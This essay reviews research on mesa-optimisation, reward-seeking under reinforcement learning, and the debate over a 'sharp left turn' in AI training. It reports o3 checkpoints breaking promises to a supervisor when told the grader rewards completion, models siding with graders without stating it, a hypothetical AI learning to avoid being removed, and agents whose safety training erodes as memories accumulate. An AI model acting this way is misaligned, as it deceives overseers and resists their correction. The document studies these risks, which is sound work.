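Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when a trained network will itself be an optimiser, and what it will optimise for. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as plans or actions, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap, which its designer optimised to keep water in the bottle, is not an optimiser because it runs no search.

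Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent, which produces the network, the base optimiser, and they call its criterion the base objective. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and its own criterion is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of one above. A meta-optimiser is a system whose task is optimisation, such as an outer loop that tunes gradient descent, whereas a mesa-optimiser optimises because searching happens to help with some other task. Hubinger and colleagues therefore set aside learned optimisers such as VeLO, which are trained to optimise.

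Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things earn the same reward, and they would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the agent that aims for red things pseudo-aligned. It would be just as capable in the new maze, but it would use that capability to reach red objects instead of doors.

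Their argument that varied tasks favour mesa-optimisers is a small calculation. Let the base optimiser have a total amount P of optimisation power to spend on N types of environment. It can spend x on building a general search procedure, which then contributes f(x) in every environment. The rest goes on habits for particular environments, which get (P − x)/N each. The best x maximises

$$\frac{P - x}{N} + f(x)$$

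which happens where f′(x) = 1/N. If each extra unit spent on the search procedure adds less than the one before, a larger N means a larger x. With f(x) = √x and P = 100, for example, the best x is 1 for two types of environment, 25 for ten, and the whole 100 for twenty.

The calculation assumes that habits do not carry over between environments and that the base optimiser finds the best division. Both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks, since general features can help in many environments without any search. In the regression experiments, more tasks did produce a general procedure in place of many stored answers, which fits the argument, but the experiments do not show that the procedure has to be a search for a goal.

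### From learning in context to having goals

Hubinger and colleagues cite RL² as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms. But a network can learn in context without having goals of its own, as the bandit network shows. It learns and seems to pursue rewards of 1, and it would go on collecting 1s even if the operators decided after training that they preferred 0s. Yet it contains only a running count and a rule about the sign of that count. It is not an optimiser by the strict definition, because it doesn't compare plans or represent an objective.

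A transformer that carries out gradient descent in context comes closer, because it searches over possible values of w with the squared error as its objective. Von Oswald and colleagues later called this "mesa-optimisation" in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023). But this objective measures only how well w fits the examples in the prompt, so a model could minimise it perfectly and still have no preference about anything that happens outside the prompt.

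A network has a goal in the sense that worries safety researchers only if it chooses actions by their expected effects on the world. There is some evidence that small agents do this. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Although planning was not built into the agent, the researchers found plans for future box movements in its activations, and when they altered those plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The agent appeared to pursue the goal it was trained on. It played a single game with many different levels, so varied levels may be enough to make planning worthwhile.

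Learning in context and having goals can therefore occur separately. To find out what a large model pursues, researchers need cases where different goals lead to different actions, such as the maze with blue doors.

### Reinforcement learning and the grader

Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research built such a test for the goal of pleasing the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour. A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the test separates what is rewarded from what is intended.

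The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other describes a grader that rewards honesty and company leaders who value finishing the task. The researchers then give both copies the same task and measure the difference in their behaviour. They don't state the grader's preference in the prompt, which would be simpler, because models often recognise that as a test. One model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward it.

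The main results come from checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader said to reward completion | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
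| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Each figure is based on about 300 attempts. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Much of the late model's gap came from the copy that read that the grader rewards honesty, since the copy that read that it rewards completion broke its promise about as often as the late model did before any fine-tuning. This suggests that the late model already acted as if completion was rewarded, and became honest when it learned that honesty would be rewarded.

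The researchers controlled for the possibility that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. They also instilled opposite beliefs about harmless coding habits, such as the use of double quotes, and paired the grader with other authorities. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

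Models also followed graders without mentioning them. On tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39–42%. In another experiment, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

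The experiments measured how beliefs about the grader change behaviour on chosen tasks, but not why. A model might value approval in itself or seek it to protect some other aim, and the definition deliberately covers both. The results also do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

The effect also does not appear in every model. A participant in ARENA, a training course in AI safety, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning may have been too brief or too narrow, but that is a guess. The negative result does show that reinforcement learning on checkable answers is not enough by itself to produce the effect.

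### Why varied training might favour general strategies

If the amount and variety of training matter, it should be possible to predict which behaviours will spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics. In the kind of reinforcement learning it describes, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward is above the group's average. A behaviour that appears in a fraction π of attempts, with a mean advantage Ā, gains log-weight in each batch of

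$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose attempts with the behaviour score g standard deviations higher than attempts without it. Their advantage over the group average is then (1 − π)g, and that of the other attempts is −πg. Applying the formula to both, the log-odds of the behaviour rise by 2κη · g · π(1 − π) per batch. For the same g, they rise about 13 times as fast for a behaviour in half of all attempts as for one in 2% of them.

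A useful behaviour that starts out rare can stay rare for a long time. The Beam team compared predictions made before reinforcement learning with the results of 318 training runs. Their predictions of how behaviours would change were more accurate when they used starting frequency and advantage together.

A month later, on 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper introduces a general framework for such questions, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

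In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training favours reward-seeking, which can be useful in many environments at once. To see how this could happen, suppose a run spreads 1,000 batches evenly over its environments. A habit that is useful in only one environment gets 100 batches of reinforcement if there are 10 environments, but only 10 batches if there are 100. A strategy that is useful in all of them gets 1,000 batches either way, provided that what the model learns about it in one environment carries over to the others.

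The conclusion depends mostly on that proviso, and the toy model includes a version of it. The model assumes that reasoning about reward gives better results on average from the start, and that this skill transfers between environments at least as well as direct skill at the tasks. It also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not improve the reward-seeking approach to that task, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. With a single environment, reward-seeking wins in the model only if it starts with an advantage or improves fast enough to catch up. The author proposes measuring these quantities in small language models before trusting the conclusion.

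The o3 experiments cannot show whether more varied training encourages reward-seeking either, because they followed one run over time and did not compare runs that differed in variety. A direct test would train copies of one model on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, using the same amount of computation for each, and then apply the contrasting documents to each copy. It should also measure how well the copies handle new tasks, because the variety that might encourage reward-seeking also turned recall into general learning in the regression experiments.

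## The dispute over evolution as an outer loop

Biological evolution resembles an outer loop. Selection changes the genes that shape brains, and the inner loop is the learning each brain does over its lifetime. In humans, the inner loop produced farming, science and space travel while the genes changed comparatively little. AI safety researchers disagree about whether something similar could happen in AI training.

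### The argument from human evolution

*A central AI alignment problem* (Nate Soares, 2022) starts from the difference between what selection favoured and what humans want. Selection favoured apes whose genes spread. These apes evolved hunger and sexual desire, which usually helped spread their genes, but no desire to spread their genes for its own sake. Their human descendants reasoned well enough to reach the Moon, although selection had never favoured skill at rocket engineering. Humans also came to understand genetics, but this did not make them want to maximise their genetic fitness, and they invented condoms.

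Soares expects AI to follow a similar course. He predicts that a system will at some point begin to work well in fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over. This is the "sharp left turn", and the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines it the same way. A rapid gain in ability alone is usually called a fast takeoff.

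Soares expects the two to separate because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning, but nothing comparable pulls a system towards its developers' goals. For example, a developer might train an AI to let certain characters remove it from a video game. A more capable version could work out that removal would prevent it from achieving its goals, and start to avoid being removed.

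In this argument, humans are mesa-optimisers and natural selection is the base optimiser. A further claim is that the inner learner soon outpaces the process that produced it.

### Pope's explanation of the human case

The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Pope accepts that humans advanced faster than evolution, but attributes this to a feature of evolution that AI training does not share.

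A brain takes a vast number of learning steps for every step of evolution. Pope assumes two updates a second and a generation of 20 years (631 million seconds), which gives about 1.26 billion updates per generation. In most species, nearly all of this learning is lost when the animal dies, and only genetic changes accumulate.

Human culture allowed some of the learning to survive, because people taught their children part of what they knew and the children added to it. If culture keeps one part in 10,000, each generation still adds about 126,000 updates' worth of learning, compared with one step of selection. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The jump therefore needed no sudden improvement in the brain, because culture preserved a large amount of learning that had previously been lost.

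The estimate assumes that one brain update contributes as much as one step of evolution, though Pope thinks it probably contributes more. It also assumes that the surviving knowledge is new rather than relearned by every generation. The fraction of one in 10,000 is a deliberately low guess, and less generous guesses change the result considerably.

| Assumptions | Speed of culture relative to evolution |
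|---|---|
| Pope's | 126,000 |
| Culture keeps one part in a million | 1,260 |
| A brain update is worth a thousandth of an evolutionary step | 126 |
| Both changes | 1.26 |

### Why Pope thinks AI training is different

Gradient descent changes a model's own parameters after every batch, and the model keeps those changes. Pope argues that to recreate evolution's situation, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose training signal leaves out the developer's aims, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer loop, and let it run without intervening. Pope considers this inefficient as well as unsafe. By Pope's count, MAML's inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as its outer loop, and Raghu and colleagues then showed that most of the inner loop's computation was unnecessary.

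Developers train many new models from scratch and discard the old ones. Reusing the old models would save little computation, because each leading model takes far more to train than the last. If every model takes ten times as much computation as its predecessor, all the earlier models together took only about 11% as much as the newest.

Pope also thought that all the tuning for GPT-4 probably used less computation than its final training run. Later figures cast doubt on this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's total spending with its own estimates of what those runs cost. The figures cover a different year and include basic research, so they do not test Pope's claim directly. Even if OpenAI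 could have put all of that computation into the final runs, they would have grown by a factor of 10, far less than a factor of a billion.

### Whether culture explains the jump

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's history in *We Don't Understand What Happened with Culture Enough* (2023). Many animals pass on what they learn, for example when the young imitate their parents. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. If passing on more learning was so valuable, selection should have improved animals' ability to do it long before humans appeared. Kulveit suspects that some other change made it worth learning more from others. One candidate is that culture began to evolve, with ideas spreading and competing much faster than genes.

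Pope replied that the animal channels are saturated, meaning that each generation passes on about as much as the one before. On this view, the channels give animals a fixed advantage, whereas human culture kept growing.

In a simple model, each generation receives a fraction r of what the previous one knew and adds one unit of its own. Knowledge levels off at 1/(1 − r), which is 2 units if r is 0.5, 10 units if r is 0.9 and 100 units if r is 0.99. If r is 1, it grows without limit. A small improvement in transmission can therefore greatly increase knowledge while brains stay the same, which supports Pope. But it also means a modest change to a learner can cause a sudden jump, which is what Soares fears.

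The late start of farming is a problem for Pope's estimate. Taken literally, the estimate means that one generation of culture adds as much as two million years of selection. Yet *Homo sapiens* existed for more than 14,000 generations before farming began about 12,000 years ago. For most of that time, either very little new knowledge survived or something else held progress back.

Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating one particular 128-bit message makes an ancestor 50% fitter. Everyone could easily pass the message on, but nobody benefits until someone finds it by chance. Nobody knows whether real culture began in a similar way, so Kulveit thinks human history cannot rule out sudden jumps in AI. Kulveit is equally sceptical of using that history to predict such jumps.

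### How much one example can show

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, responded to Pope in 2023. He argues that researchers would find it reassuring about AI if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, so the actual history must be at least somewhat worrying.

Pope answered that Mowshowitz's alternative history is nearly impossible, and that an observation is evidence for a theory only if it would be less likely if the theory were false. Let T be the theory that learning systems in general tend to make sharp left turns. Suppose we give T a probability of 20% before looking at human history, and that the human jump was certain if T is true. Bayes' rule then gives these results.

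| Chance of the human jump if T is false | Probability of T after seeing the jump |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |

Pope puts the chance in the first column near 100%, because culture would have released the stored learning whether or not T is true. Soares's argument works only if the figure is low. Someone who shares Kulveit's doubts should choose a figure in between. The human case is then some evidence for T, but how much depends on a number that nobody can measure.

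Mowshowitz also considered Pope's conditions for a repeat too strict, arguing that a dangerous inner learner could arise by accident, at a much lower ratio of inner to outer steps, and under supervision that was present but inadequate. Pope replied that the conditions described only how the evolutionary mechanism could recur, not every route to misalignment.

Pope and Mowshowitz also disagreed about goals. Pope argued that modern humans are new learners trained on new data, so their use of contraception does not show a trained system behaving differently after deployment. Mowshowitz was not reassured, because developers will also keep training new systems on new data. Pope replied that developers influence a system's alignment by choosing its data and training conditions.

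### Whether AI has a second level of learning

A reasoning model writes out many steps before it answers. One participant in the debate asked whether this brings back evolution's two levels, with the reasoning as the inner loop and reinforcement learning as the outer loop. If each token counts as an inner step, a 20,000-token attempt gives the learner that many steps before the next weight update, compared with 1.26 billion in a human generation. Another participant pointed out that training can reinforce particular steps of the reasoning, whereas a person's experiences do not enter their genes. Each attempt also starts from weights that already contain information about human values.

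The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a loose analogy but still expects a sharp left turn. Byrnes worries about autonomous learning, in which a system keeps improving without new outside training data. For example, a group of mathematicians could spend a month in a locked building and come out knowing more mathematics, because they generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on them without limit. Byrnes thinks Pope concentrates on how much knowledge people pass on and neglects selection and open-ended accumulation.

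Pope argued in 2023 that autonomous learning works only where a system can judge its outputs better than it can produce them. A chess program can determine who won, and a proof checker can verify a proof, but most scientific theories and military strategies have no such quick test. Byrnes replies that people developed mathematics without proof checkers, and that their judgement improved with practice. AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics. But mathematics is unusually easy to check by computer, so these results do not settle whether AI systems could learn as freely in economics or law.

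Byrnes proposes a different analogy, with an imaginary designer in place of evolution. The designer gives early humans drives such as hunger and curiosity, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and then leaves. The designer returns today to find ice cream, video games and contraceptives. People still have the same drives, but they have invented options that the designer never tested. An AI that keeps making discoveries could similarly move beyond the situations in which its developers tested its goals. This version of the argument does not depend on a ratio of a billion to one, but it assumes that the designer stays away, and AI developers can supervise their systems much more closely.

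The AI industry can also look like an outer loop, in which developers copy the methods of the most successful training runs. Byrnes argued that a single run could produce importantly new abilities, for example from a better algorithm. Pope answered that no developer would suddenly have 100,000 to a billion times as much computation as its predecessors, which a repeat of the human case would require. A jump from a better algorithm would have a different cause, so evolution would not be evidence for it.

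Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems could speed up AI research, as the agents in *TasteVal* have begun to do, or they could seek out their own training data. Pope considers the second route riskier and more like human culture, but expects both to allow experiments along the way.

### Systems that keep what they learn

When Byrnes wrote in early 2025, publicly available models could accumulate learning only within a context window or during training. Several research systems from 2025 and 2026 retain more of what they learn.

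| System | What it keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| LaMer (2025) | Written reflections | Several attempts at one task |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet (2025) | Notes and reusable code | Across different problems |
| SEAL (2025) | Changes to the model's weights | Across successive updates |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Improved versions of an agent's code | Across generations of agents |
| PBPT (2026) | Weights and hyperparameters | The whole training run |

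In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave a language model a memory it could edit between problems. On a number puzzle called the Game of 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% after it found and began reusing a Python solution, without any change to its weights. This is a small example of accumulated learning causing a sudden jump, but only within one kind of puzzle.

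SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, has two explicit loops. In the inner loop, the model writes its own training data and fine-tunes on it. The outer loop rewards the model for writing data that improve its later performance. Accuracy on questions about newly learned passages reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when the model trained on the passages alone. However, the model forgot more of the earlier material as updates accumulated. In the simple model of culture, SEAL's r is below 1.

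The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Jenny Zhang and colleagues, lets coding agents rewrite their own code and saves the successful versions for later agents to build on. Its score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, and automatic tests scored every version.

In these systems, later learners build on what earlier ones learned, which is the feature Pope considered decisive in human history. But the systems do not have a comparable amount of wasted learning to put to use, because the models had already learned much of human culture in training.

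### The ratio of inner to outer steps as a safety variable

Pope's estimate multiplies the number of inner steps per outer step by the value of each step and the fraction that lasts. The fraction is zero for an agent that clears its context after every task, however long the agent runs. Keeping permanent notes raises the fraction, and running the agent longer between weight updates raises the number of steps. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) treats the whole dispute as a question about a similar property, "optimization slack", which is roughly the freedom an inner process has between outer steps.

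Pope suggests looking for any part of a system that updates itself about a billion times more often than the outer optimiser. This test would miss the cases that worry Mowshowitz, in which fewer but more valuable steps are enough. However, unlike evolution, developers can choose the ratio of inner to outer updates, and can inspect and delete an agent's notes.

Selecting learners by score more often can reveal hidden incentives, so more frequent outer steps are not always safer. Even if developers rarely select learners, a supervisor can frequently check what an agent has learned and stop it if necessary, without rewarding any behaviour.

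### What would favour each side

Developers could run two copies of an agent with the same frozen weights and let only one keep its memories. At regular intervals, they would test both for new abilities and for trained behaviour such as honesty and accepting shutdown. Soares's view predicts that, beyond some level of ability, the copy with memories would improve in many unrelated fields at once while its trained behaviour failed. Pope's view predicts that this copy would improve more steadily, mostly where it can check its own work, and that its trained behaviour would largely survive.

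A good result with a weak agent would not settle the matter, because Soares expects the turn only once a system is capable enough. Soares is also not reassured by a model's correct answers to moral questions. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, and so could systems that pass certain high but unspecified thresholds of ability without a turn. Soares admits that sceptics may therefore remain unconvinced until it is too late.

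Pope proposes testing whether advances in capability undermine alignment techniques. Pope lists eight techniques and eleven advances, and expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. Mowshowitz objects that success at similar levels of ability is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

Some evidence bears on the second half of the prediction. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao and colleagues found that safety training could weaken as agents accumulated memories, even in agents built on leading models of the time. Trained behaviour can therefore erode without any weight update. But the agents did not suddenly become more capable across many fields, so this was not a sharp left turn.
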